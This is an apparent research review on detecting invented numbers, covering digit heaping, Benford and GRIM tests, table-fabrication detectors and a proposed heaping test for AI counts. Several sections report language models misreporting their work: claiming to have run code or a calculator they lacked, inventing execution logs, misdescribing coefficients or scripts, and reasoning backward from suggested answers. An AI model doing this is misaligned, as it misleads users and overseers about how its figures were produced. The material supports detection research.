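None of these differences is large enough to tell whether a single table was invented. The gap in repeated values is about 0.63 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed, this measure alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

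Huang and colleagues also compared each table's wording with its digits. They expected a model to be good at imitating headings and row labels, which follow conventions, but worse at imitating the numbers that an experiment would produce. To measure this, they made two versions of every table. In one, a placeholder replaced each number. The other kept only the numbers and split them into digits, so that 12.34 became "1 2 . 3 4". A separate language model then processed both versions, and they calculated how predictable each one was to that model. The usual measure is perplexity:

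$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the separate model gave to each token, given the tokens before it, and *n* is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Lower values mean more predictable text. The mismatch score is

$$f = \text{sign}(z) \ln(1 + |z|), \qquad z = \text{PPL}_{\text{digits}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{wording}}$$

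Suppose a real table has a perplexity of 8 for its digits and 30 for its wording. Then *z* is −22 and *f* is −3.14. An invented table with more conventional wording might have perplexities of 9 and 14, which give an *f* of −1.79. The higher score means its digits are more surprising, relative to its wording, than the real table's. Comparing two parts of the same table helps because an unusual topic is likely to affect both.

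### How much of the detection comes from digits?

The full detector combined the mismatch score with other features of the tables and reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o. Three doctoral students in computer science scored 0.66 on 25 real and 25 invented tables. The comparison favours the detector, which had trained on 1,490 labelled papers and judged whole papers, often with several tables each, while the students saw one table at a time.

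The results for separate groups of features show which ones the detector relied on. The separate language model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The last column gives the share of invented papers detected at a threshold intended to give a 5 percent false positive rate on human papers.

| Features | AUROC | Invented papers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between digits and wording | 0.637 | 14% |
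| Perplexity of the wording | 0.850 | 19% |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.890 | 26% |
| Digit and decimal-place statistics | 0.950 | 70% |
| Table structure, such as rows and columns | 0.963 | 85% |
| Everything combined | 0.987 | 93% |

Huang and colleagues describe the mismatch score as their key feature, but by itself it did worse than every other group of features. It reached 0.756 and 0.794 when other models replaced GPT-2. Statistics of the numbers worked well, which is good evidence that a known model can leave a recognisable pattern in them. However, the shape of the tables worked slightly better, and that shape doesn't indicate whether anyone ran an experiment.

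In this comparison, every paper by a model had invented results and the human papers served as the genuine ones, so the detector could succeed by recognising a model's style of table. It might then flag real results that a researcher had asked a model to lay out, and miss a model's invented figures if someone typed them into a hand-made table. Checking whether it detects invention or only style would require tables that a model had formatted from real measurements.

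The detector also did much worse on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. The AUROC fell to 0.883, and the share detected at the 5 percent threshold fell from 93.3 to 21.8 percent. If 100 of 10,000 submitted papers were GPT-5.2 fabrications, the detector would flag about 22 of them and, at its actual false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent, about 535 genuine papers, so only about 4 percent of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

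When Huang and colleagues applied the test to 1,469 papers from two recent conferences, it flagged 17, fewer than the roughly 73 expected from a 5 percent false-alarm rate if every paper were genuine. They treat a flag as a reason to read the paper closely, not as evidence of misconduct.

### Realistic digits in unrealistic data

Other studies from 2026 tested whether invented data resemble real data, but did not try to detect fabrication. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the output of 15 models with seven real surveys on subjects such as marriage, health and attitudes. They examined how answers were distributed, how they were related, and the order of events in people's lives. The models reduced the variety of real people to a few simplified types. None of the five kinds of pattern tested concerned digits,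 and a survey file could have ordinary last digits while describing a population that is far too uniform.

In the real hip-fracture records, patients who stayed in hospital longer had more rehabilitation, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.84 in Gemini's data, 0.41 in GPT's and only 0.02 in Claude's, although Claude's averages matched the real ones well. In Claude's data, 24 of the 1,000 patients also had more rehabilitation than Japanese payment rules would normally allow for their time in hospital.

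A heaping test on the same files would have produced a false alarm. The invented scores for patients' ability to care for themselves were all multiples of 5, which gives a Whipple's index of 500. But this measure, the Barthel Index, moves in steps of 5, so the real scores were multiples of 5 too, and any other value would have been suspicious.

Missing values were more informative. Of 23,843 otherwise eligible real records, 49 percent lacked at least one value that the researchers needed. The researchers excluded those records, so their comparison sample had no missing values, and neither did the invented files. But an unedited file of hospital records with no missing values would be hard to believe, as Wjst had argued about the eye-surgery trial.

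Leading digits can mislead in a different way. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?* describes a study in which GPT-4o invented data sets of 1,000 cities, web pages or companies. Real data of these kinds often follow a power law, with a few very large values and many small ones, and the exponent measures how quickly large values become rare. When asked for realistic city populations, GPT-4o produced data with an exponent of about 1.65. When asked explicitly for a power law, it produced exponents of about 3 for cities and between 4 and 5 for web traffic. These web data had too few extreme values and bunched in steps, although they looked convincing on a graph.

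The exponent also affects the leading digits. If the probability density falls as *x* to the power −α and the smallest value is a power of ten, the share of values that begin with 1 is

$$P(1) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-\alpha}}{1 - 10^{1-\alpha}}$$

If the study's exponents are α in this formula, 47 percent of the numbers would start with 1 at an exponent of 1.65 and 76 percent at an exponent of 3, compared with 30.1 percent under Benford's law. Real data that followed a power law with an exponent of 2 would give 56 percent. A Benford test would reject all three, so it could not distinguish the invented cities from real ones.

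### Laboratory data and the limits of testing

Invented laboratory data are even harder to recognise by their digits. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) imitated measurements of quantum devices using a ChatGPT application that writes and runs Python code. Simple physical equations describe many of these experiments, so the application could calculate an ideal result and then add noise and sudden jumps. The researchers also had it reproduce the noise of a common laboratory instrument.

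They suggest looking at how the numbers are recorded. An instrument reports a fixed number of digits, whereas a program may calculate many more decimal places or round differently. The noise in different columns may also be inconsistent. These checks can catch careless fakes, but Frolov and Kravchenko found that the application could produce files that pass such checks.

The application could also alter real data. In one test, it added a narrow strip of new values to a genuine measurement, which made an ordinary result look like possible evidence of a new state of matter. Most of the file was still real, so a digit test on the whole file would mainly have examined genuine readings.

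Fabricators who know about a test can prepare for it, with or without a language model. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) considers traders who know that customs officials check leading digits and adjust their false declarations to fit the law. It proposes tests for that situation but says they can only indicate where officials should look more closely. In 2023, Wilkinson was less worried about fabricators with language models, on the grounds that most are unskilled and wouldn't know what to ask for. This assumes the model won't supply the missing knowledge itself.

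Digit tests are still worth running because they take little effort and need only one column of figures. A strong last-digit pattern in a measurement that should have none is a good reason to question the data. But in the eye-surgery data, a wrong age or a weekend visit was easier to interpret, because an analyst could ask for an explanation of a specific record. Relationships between variables can still be evidence of invented data when the digits look normal, provided that someone knows the real relationships.

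Frolov and Kravchenko considered statistical tests, watermarks and detection software, and concluded that, for now, sharing the full primary data works better than any of them. A published paper may show five to ten data sets out of hundreds or thousands. The complete record of an experiment includes thousands of files with times, temperatures and instrument settings that must all agree. ChatGPT could make a few convincing figures, but it lost track of its changes over a long series and could not reliably return to an earlier version of a file.

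## How can one tell whether a single number was ever computed?

If a model reports that 37 of 212 customer addresses are in Germany, no heaping index or digit test can show whether it counted them. Other checks can help with a single figure, but they all need additional information.

| Check | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | The same data and a clear question | Whether the figure is right |
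| Reading the execution record | A log kept by the system, not by the model | Whether the claimed calculation ran |
| Testing arithmetic consistency | Related figures, such as the sample size | Whether the figure is possible |
| Asking again in fresh conversations | Repeated access to the same model | Whether the answer is stable |
| Inspecting internal activity | The model's weights and specialist tools | How the model may have reached the figure |

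### Recomputing the figure

A short program can count the German addresses and return 44, which proves that 37 is wrong. The error doesn't prove that the model never counted, because people and programs miscount too. A correct figure is also weak evidence that the model calculated it.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, describe an example from an older multiple-choice test. The question asked how quickly water soaks into soil after two and five hours, and how much soaks in overall. A model wrote a program and then listed its supposed output as 3.87, 1.515 and 7.387. These figures matched the correct option, so the model got full credit. But its program had the formula reversed and would have returned about 4.63 for the first value. The model may have copied the figures from the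 answer options.

### Reading the execution record

A model's claim to have computed a number is easiest to check when the model can't run code. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python, although it had no tool for doing so in those tests. It sometimes said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In one exchange, it claimed to have generated a large prime number with code, but the number was divisible by 3, which the model then attributed to a copying mistake. According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 could run Python, so a similar claim from that version might have been true, and checking it would have required the log.

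Ran and colleagues built a test, AtmosCoder-Bench, that produces such a record for every answer. It contains 436 problems from 13 textbooks on atmospheric and environmental science. The model has to write a program for each problem, the test system runs it, and only the program's output counts. Ran and colleagues published the test in August 2026, partly because they had found, in two earlier benchmarks, descriptions of calculations that never took place. In one of those benchmarks, the model QwQ-32B claimed to have verified a result numerically but had not. The benchmark's creators had attributed the model's wrong answer to gaps in knowledge and weak logic.

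They then searched the replies of eight model configurations, each tested both with code and in ordinary prose, for statements that a computer had run something and returned a result. The search flagged 26 replies. Two automated annotators and two human experts reviewed these and confirmed ten as inventions. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a weak model adapted to climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small general model. None came from frontier models, the most capable available.

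In one case, ClimateGPT wrote a program, then a session with a grading tool that doesn't exist, which showed a result of 1,500,000. The program returns 0.000005, which is correct, so the model passed despite the invented result. In another case, the model showed two sessions that both gave 0.05, as if one confirmed the other. The second session contained a square root that equals 0.2333, which is also what the model's own program returned. The right answer was 1.29.

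One of the Qwen cases is harder to classify. The model listed nine outputs, some with 15 digits, and wrote that its code produced them. When Ran and colleagues ran the code, the real output matched the model's numbers only in the first six digits. Rerunning the same program would not normally change the later digits, so the model had predicted the output instead of reading it. But six correct digits are very unlikely to be luck, so the model had probably worked the values out in its reasoning. The numbers would then be computed, though not by running the code as the model claimed. An execution record can therefore refute a claim about running code without showing that the model did no calculation.

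The ten cases are a minimum because the search looked for particular wording and excluded the models' reasoning text. Ran and colleagues did not estimate how often models invent runs. Finding none in the frontier models they searched doesn't mean such models never do it, and the pre-release o3 was a frontier model at the time.

Strong models sometimes misreported their method. One air pollution problem required a set of published coefficients named after Turner. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, reported using them but calculated with a different set, named after Briggs. The code ran, so the answer was a computed number, but it was computed with the wrong coefficients. Someone checking the record would have had to read the code to notice.

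Reading the code also guards against programs that calculate nothing. A program that only returns 44 will still run and produce a normal log. Ran and colleagues checked their own reference solutions for this problem by searching for answers written in as constants and by changing the inputs to see whether the output changed. The last step is to compare the output with the figure in the reply, since a model may round or miscopy it.

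### Is the figure arithmetically possible?

An analyst can sometimes rule out a figure without seeing the data. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies to averages of whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 5. If 20 people each give a rating, the total is a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 20.

Suppose a model reports a mean of 3.47. Multiplying by 20 gives a total of 69.4, so the nearest possible totals are 69 and 70. But 69/20 = 3.45 and 70/20 = 3.50, so no 20 whole-number ratings can have a mean of 3.47. More generally, a mean *m*, rounded to two decimal places, is possible for *n* whole numbers only if some whole number *k* satisfies

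$$\left|\frac{k}{n} - m\right| \le 0.005$$

The same reasoning works for percentages. If a model's answer includes the claim that 20.9 percent of the 212 addresses are German, the count would have to be about 44.3. Forty-four addresses would be 20.8 percent and 45 would be 21.2 percent, so no whole number of addresses rounds to 20.9 percent.

The test becomes less useful as samples grow. With 20 people, only one in five two-decimal values is possible, so the test would reject about 80 percent of means with arbitrary decimals. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible. Averaging several questions has a similar effect, because 20 people who each answer five questions supply 100 numbers.

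A preference for certain digits can also help an invented mean pass. Every possible mean for 20 people ends in 0 or 5 when written to two decimals, so a model that always used those endings would pass every time. Genuine means from groups of 20 would show the same heaping.

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone invented the mean. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 could have given ratings that add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. Brown and Heathers introduced the test in *The GRIM Test* and applied it to 260 recent psychology articles. Of these, 71 contained means they could test, and 36 of those had at least one that appeared impossible. They requested the data for 21 articles and received nine data sets. In all nine cases they confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. The test is therefore good at finding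 mistakes, but it doesn't show what caused them. Jordan Anaya later developed a similar test for standard deviations.

### Asking again

A user can ask a model for the number of items in the same list in several fresh conversations, where it can't repeat a number it has already written, and see whether the answers match. If the answers are 37, 52 and 50, at least two are wrong, though the model might have been estimating or miscounting instead of inventing.

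Agreement between answers is weak evidence that a model counted. If a model picks 50 with a probability of 0.9, it will answer 50 in all five of five conversations about 59 percent of the time. Two of the invented runs that Ran and colleagues confirmed reappeared unchanged when the same model attempted the same problem a second time.

Real calculations can also produce the same wrong answer. On a problem about effective gravity, 16 model configurations made three attempts each, and 27 of the 48 attempts returned the same wrong value. A second model would often have returned that value again.

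Changing the data is a better test than repeating the question. If a user removes ten German addresses from the list, the correct count will fall by ten. A model that answers "50" before and after the change has given at least one wrong count, and may never have counted.

Ran and colleagues did something similar with 346 of their problems, writing five versions of each with new numbers. Of the models' 10,430 wrong answers to these versions, 173 matched the answer to the original problem. In one case, the answer should have changed from 680.5 to 741.3, but twelve models still gave the old one, apparently because they had memorized the textbook problem. These answers came from programs that ran, so an execution record alone would not have revealed the mistake.

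### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a calculation in the model's internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found activity that represented an intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, mentioned earlier, they found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was apparently guessing, although it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

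They then gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and put the cosine at 0.8. (The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.) When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to the suggested 4, the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, the model's working led to that one instead. A suggestion did not change the result for the square root.

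Anyone can try the last part of this experiment without access to the model's internals, by suggesting different answers in separate conversations. If the model's figure changes to match the suggestion, the model probably didn't calculate it independently.

Internal inspection is too slow for routine use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the activity behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Inspection also requires the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Trained readouts of internal activity are quicker, but they don't show that the model used the information they detect.

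### Genuine figures with invented explanations

Checking a number doesn't check the claims around it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an incident from September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was helping to prepare that paper. The model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files. In the same exchange, it misdescribed a script's purpose, said the study had no test of questions with long chains of look-ups, and based a mock hostile review on a study design it had not checked.

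Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is one incident, so it can't show how often models mix real and fabricated material. But anyone who had checked only the tables would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted the rest.

Sánchez recommends a "receipt" for each claim, meaning a pointer to a specific place in a stored file that a third party can open and check. A citation is not enough, because the cited text may not support the claim. For a count, the receipt could be the execution record and the list the program read.

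A model's stated confidence is no substitute for checking whether it computed a number. Sánchez tested six leading models on 41 questions about a set of made-up financial documents. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, the models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72 percent of their wrong answers. This share fell to about half under an alternative scoring method.

### Why digit tests need these checks

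To learn whether round numbers (here, multiples of 5) are related to a lack of computation, researchers need answers whose origins they already know.

Suppose a model gives 200 counts, and execution records show that a program produced 100 of them and that no program ran for the other 100. If 20 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are round, then no program ran for 60 of the 80 round answers, and roundness is a useful clue for this model and this task. But if the model also rounded what its programs returned, 60 answers in each group might be round. Heaping across all 200 answers would then be stronger, but roundness would not help tell the groups apart.

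The second group would need further checks because it would contain some computed numbers as well as estimates and rhetorically chosen ones. A model can count a short list without running code, and the Qwen example suggests that it can even calculate several digits correctly. Changing the lists and asking again would help to separate answers that depend on the data from those that don't. The ten invented runs in AtmosCoder-Bench are far too few to test for digit preference, and Ran and colleagues did not collect them for that purpose.

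## How would a heaping test for model answers work?

No study seems to have applied a heaping index to a model's counts while also recording which counts a program produced. The test proposed here combines demographic indices with statistical methods from surveys and model evaluations. A researcher would give a model many lists of known length, with and without a code tool, and check whether its answers contain more or fewer round numbers (multiples of 5) than the true counts do.

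### Choosing the lists

The lists could contain customer addresses, and the model could be asked to count the German ones. The true counts should cover Whipple's usual range, 23 to 62, with equally many lists for each count, so that exactly one-fifth of them are round. A model that counts correctly will then have a Whipple's index (*W*) of 100 and a Myers' index of 0. Shao and colleagues similarly chose arithmetic problems whose correct answers had evenly spread digits. The total number of addresses should vary independently of the number of German ones, or a model could do well by guessing a fixed share of the total.

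The range from 23 to 62 suits only models that make mistakes there. Dai and Fan found a median counting capacity of 50 identical items, but Claude Fable 5 reached 317. It would count nearly every list of 23 to 62 such items correctly, so its index would stay near 100 even if it heaped badly on longer lists. For that model, the lists could have 323 to 362 items, which keeps the last digits in the same order as in the original range.

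Testers need a trial run to find the right range for each model, because accuracy typically drops from over 80 percent to under 20 percent within a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Capacity also depends on the list's format. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Models differ even more when they count objects in images. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Grok 4.20 was about 80 percent accurate only up to 3 objects, while the two strongest Gemini models were still at or near 80 percent with 60 objects. Cluttered real-world pictures would produce many mistakes in the usual range. In *CountQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, gave the exact count for 27.6 percent of pictures with 21 to 50 objects, and OpenAI's o3 did so for 13.0 percent.

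### Asking for the counts

Each question should go into a fresh conversation, so that the model can't repeat or adjust an earlier answer. The model gets every list once without tools and once with a code tool and an instruction to use it. If the execution record shows that the program returned 47 but the model wrote "50", the model rounded a computed number. If the answers heap only when the model has no tool, the heaped answers are probably estimates, miscounts or inventions, but the test can't distinguish between these.

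The wording of the questions has to stay the same throughout, because it can affect how much people round, and perhaps how much models do. A’Hearn and colleagues describe a sharp fall in age heaping in southern Italy between the censuses of 1881 and 1901, although literacy in the same age groups hardly changed. The statistical office had changed its procedures and now asked for the month and year of birth on its family form instead of the age. Researchers could repeat the test, asking for "the exact number", to see whether the heaping shrinks.

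Some replies will contain no usable number. Dai and Fan told models to return only a single integer, yet 8.6 percent of 45,287 replies broke that format, mostly at list lengths where the model was already miscounting. Dropping those replies without reporting them would remove the hardest lists from the data. Their program took the last whole number in a reply as the answer, but in a reply about addresses, that number could be a postcode.

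### Comparing the answers with the true counts

The next step is to calculate both indices for the answers and for the true counts. Some answers will fall outside the range, such as 20 for a list of 23. Whipple's index leaves these out, so it also helps to compare the share of round numbers among all the answers with the one-fifth share among the true counts.

The true counts are spread evenly, so Myers' index doesn't need its blending step. Chance alone would bring the index to about 12 for 100 answers and about 5 for 560, so zero is the wrong benchmark. Simulated samples of the same size show how high the index can go by chance.

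Because tuned models avoided round numbers in Ansari's study, an index near or below 100 doesn't rule out rhetorically chosen numbers. It also helps to count how often each number appears, since the index misses a preference for numbers that aren't round. In Khoshnoodi and Bargal's tests with 1 to 20 repetitions, 10 made up 13.7 percent of the answers and 12 made up 7.6 percent, but only the 10s would raise the index.

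The researcher should then repeat the comparison on the wrong answers alone, because correct answers weaken the pattern. If a model counts 90 percent of the lists correctly and gives a wrong round number for the rest, about 28 percent of all its answers are round, and *W* is 140. Among its wrong answers, *W* is 500.

One-fifth is still the right benchmark for wrong answers if the mistakes don't depend on the true count. If a model is sometimes 3 too high on lists of every length, the last digits of its wrong answers will still be evenly spread. But some models go wrong only at certain lengths. In Ait Hou and colleagues' study, a Qwen model turned 11 into 12 and 15 into 14, which suggests a preference for even numbers. Those wrong answers alone would give a *W* of 0, as if the model were avoiding round numbers. A table of true counts against answers would distinguish the two patterns.

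### How many answers the test needs

NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for testing whether a share differs from an expected value. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power), it is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here *p₀* is the expected share of round numbers, 0.20, and *p₁* is the share the test should be able to detect. For a *W* of 160, *p₁* is 0.32, and the formula gives (1.176/0.12)², or about 96.

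| *W* to detect | Share of round answers | Round-number excess (*b*) | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 0.25 | 36 |
| 160 | 32% | 0.15 | 96 |
| 125 | 25% | 0.06 | 530 |
| 110 | 22% | 0.03 | 3,200 |
| 75 (avoidance) | 15% | – | 470 |

Three lists of each length from 23 to 62 make 120 lists, which is enough to detect an index of 160. Fourteen of each make 560, which is enough to detect an index of 125. If the researcher tests only wrong answers, these totals must be counted in wrong answers instead of lists. With a model that miscounts a fifth of its lists, the researcher would need about 480 lists to get 96 wrong answers.

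The formula relies on a normal approximation, for which NIST recommends a correction that adds about 8 answers for an index of 160 and 20 for an index of 125. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, so an exact binomial test is safer for the smaller samples. The formula is also cautious because it treats every answer as a random draw, whereas a model that counts correctly will give round answers exactly one-fifth of the time.

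A result of "no heaping" means little if the test used too few answers. If a model's true index is 125, a test with 100 answers will miss the heaping about three times in four. Benford tests often need larger samples. Cano-Rodríguez calculates that when evenly spread leading digits replace a quarter of a Benford sample, the sample needs 264 numbers for the expected chi-square to reach the 5 percent cut-off.

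The replies that Dai and Fan collected are public, so anyone could calculate a first set of indices from them. But they asked about each length only once, so each scan has at most 40 answers between 23 and 62. Each scan also stopped soon after the model had clearly lost count, so it contains few wrong answers.

### Why repeated answers count for less

All these totals assume independent answers, and five answers about the same list are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes. If the answers in a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each answer counts in full. For the cases in between, survey statisticians use the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, credits to Kish:

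$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

In this test, *n* is the number of answers per list and *ρ* is the correlation between them, meaning how strongly one round answer to a list predicts another. With 100 lists, five answers to each and a *ρ* of 0.9, the design effect is 4.6, so the 500 answers are equivalent to about 500/4.6 = 109 independent ones. The 400 extra answers add only as much information as about nine independent ones, so it is better to write new lists than to collect more answers to the same lists.

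Repeated answers aren't always identical, even at a temperature of 0. Dai and Fan scanned Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at that setting, and its results matched each other no more often than those of models without that setting.

If a researcher repeats questions, the margin of error should come from resampling whole lists. A program draws lists at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each and recalculates *W*. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form an interval, and heaping or avoidance is likely if that interval excludes 100. Khoshnoodi and Bargal resampled whole video clips in this way 2,000 times, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does the same with groups of related questions.

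To draw conclusions about language models in general, researchers need many models as well as many lists. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for this kind of analysis is about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 models a nominal 5 percent test gives false alarms 8 to 12 percent of the time. Models with different names may also be the same model. When Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude names offered by a reseller, all eight made nearly the same mistakes, and the operator later confirmed that they all used one kind of model.

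### What the round-number excess says about the answers

Let *h* be the share of answers that are heaped, meaning that a preference for certain numbers shaped them, and let *r* be the share of those that are round. If one-fifth of the other answers are round, the total share of round answers is *p* = *hr* + 0.20(1 − *h*), and the round-number excess is

$$b = \frac{p - 0.20}{0.80} = h \times \frac{r - 0.20}{0.80}$$

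Since *r* can't exceed 1, the excess *b* can't exceed *h*, the share of heaped answers. If *b* is 0.15, at least 15 percent of the answers are heaped. If only 70 percent of the heaped answers were round, *b* would be 0.625*h*, so the share would be 24 percent.

The bound fails if more than one-fifth of the other answers are round. When 40 percent of the true values are multiples of 5, a model that reports all of them correctly has a *b* of 0.25 even though none of its answers are heaped. If the share *u* of true values that are round is known, (*p* − *u*)/(1 − *u*) restores the bound. Because of sampling error, the 95 percent interval for *b* runs from about 0.10 to 0.20 when 32 percent of 560 independent answers are round, so "at least 10 percent" is the safer claim.

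The share of invented answers can be smaller or larger than *b*. It can be smaller because rounded counts and honest estimates also heap on round numbers, and larger because invented numbers that aren't round add nothing to *b*.

Italian census data show that a heaping index is little help in identifying the cause of the heaping. A'Hearn and colleagues calculate a *W* of 129 for literate men in southern cities in 1871 and 130 for illiterate women in the northern countryside. The head of the statistical office also complained that local officials in some towns had written whole age tables "from the imagination". He recognized these tables because they listed more old people than middle-aged ones, and he added that more skillful inventions might have gone unnoticed.

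### The chance that one round figure is invented

How suspicious a single round figure is depends on how common invention is. Say 30 percent of a model's figures are invented, and 80 percent of the invented ones are round, compared with 20 percent of the computed ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given round figure is invented is

$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{round}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} = 0.63$$

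More than a third of the round figures are still computed. If only 5 percent of all figures are invented, the probability that a round figure is invented drops to 0.04/0.23 = 0.17, even though the model rounds invented figures just as often. For a figure that isn't round, the probability is about 0.10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

Even if every invented figure were round, a round figure would not be certain to be invented, because a fifth of the computed figures are round anyway. The probability would rise only to 0.68 if 30 percent of all figures were invented, and to 0.21 if 5 percent were. If only 5 percent of invented figures were round, as might happen in a model that avoids round numbers, a round figure would be less likely to be invented than any other figure. With 30 percent of all figures invented, the probabilities would be 0.10 for a round figure and 0.34 for any other.

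Several round figures in one reply look more suspicious than one. Suppose a model invents either all the figures in a reply or none, and whether each figure is round doesn't depend on the others. Five round figures then raise the probability that the figures were invented from 5 percent to 98 percent. But a model that rounds one computed figure in a reply will probably round the others too, and then five round figures are hardly better evidence than one.

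The shares of 80 and 20 percent are illustrative. Real shares would have to be measured in runs with and without a code tool, like those in the proposed test, and they might not hold for another model or kind of question.

### False alarms outside the test

In the proposed test, the researcher controls the true counts because many quantities in ordinary answers are already round, such as meeting lengths or orders for goods that come in packs of ten. If 35 percent of the true values are multiples of 5, a test with a 20 percent baseline will report heaping in about 93 percent of samples of 100 figures, even when every figure is correct.

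A model may also round because a user asked "roughly how many" or because the company that runs the chatbot told it to keep figures simple. If the analyst knows the instruction, they can round the true values in the same way before comparing them with the model's figures. Figures that a model quotes from a document belong in a separate group, because their digits reflect how the document's author rounds.

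Mixed units can hide heaps. A model that picks 100 miles and converts it will write 161 kilometres, which looks like a measurement. Each unit needs its own analysis and, as with the months in the breastfeeding survey, its own definition of a round number.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. Twenty models, two conditions and two indices make 80 tests, and at the 5 percent level about four of them would look significant by chance. Holm's correction first compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/80, then the next with 0.05/79, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. *evalci* offers both and applies them to every comparison, including those the analyst doesn't report. Stricter thresholds need larger samples. At 0.05/80, detecting an index of 160 takes about 215 answers instead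 of 96.

### Text without known answers

Most text by language models comes without a list of true values, so an analyst has to estimate the expected share of round numbers from another source, such as comparable figures with known origins. To judge the company headcounts that a model states, for example, the analyst could collect headcounts from annual reports by companies of similar size, in similar countries and industries. The election researchers who studied whole-number percentages simulated their baseline instead, which they could do because they knew how many voters each polling station had.

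For headcounts in the thousands, the test could count multiples of 100 as round. If 60 percent of the model's figures and 35 percent of those in the annual reports are round, the excess is (0.60 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.38. If we instead assumed evenly spread digits, we would expect only 1 percent of the figures to be round, and the excess would be 0.60.

A second baseline from news articles about similar companies would make the result easier to interpret. Journalists round too, so if 58 percent of their headcounts are round, the model may only be following their convention.

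The baseline is also a sample, so the comparison is less certain. Distinguishing a share of 32 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 210 independent figures in each set. The analyst should keep figures from the same reply together when resampling, and exclude years, dates, list numbers and repeated figures from both sets.

The analyst can check the method by splitting the sourced figures at random into two halves and testing one against the other. Over many splits, about 5 percent should give a false alarm. The analyst can also have the model copy headcounts from supplied reports and check that the copied figures show no more heaping than the originals.

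Where the true headcounts are available, comparing them directly is still better, because it shows which figures are wrong.

A developer could also train a model to avoid the pattern, either on purpose or as a side effect of rewarding answers that look precise. The model might then write 47 or 52 where it used to write 50, without counting any better. A comparison with sourced headcounts would find nothing unusual. The index might also fall to 100 in the list test, but the researcher would still see that the answers were wrong and didn't change when someone added or removed items.
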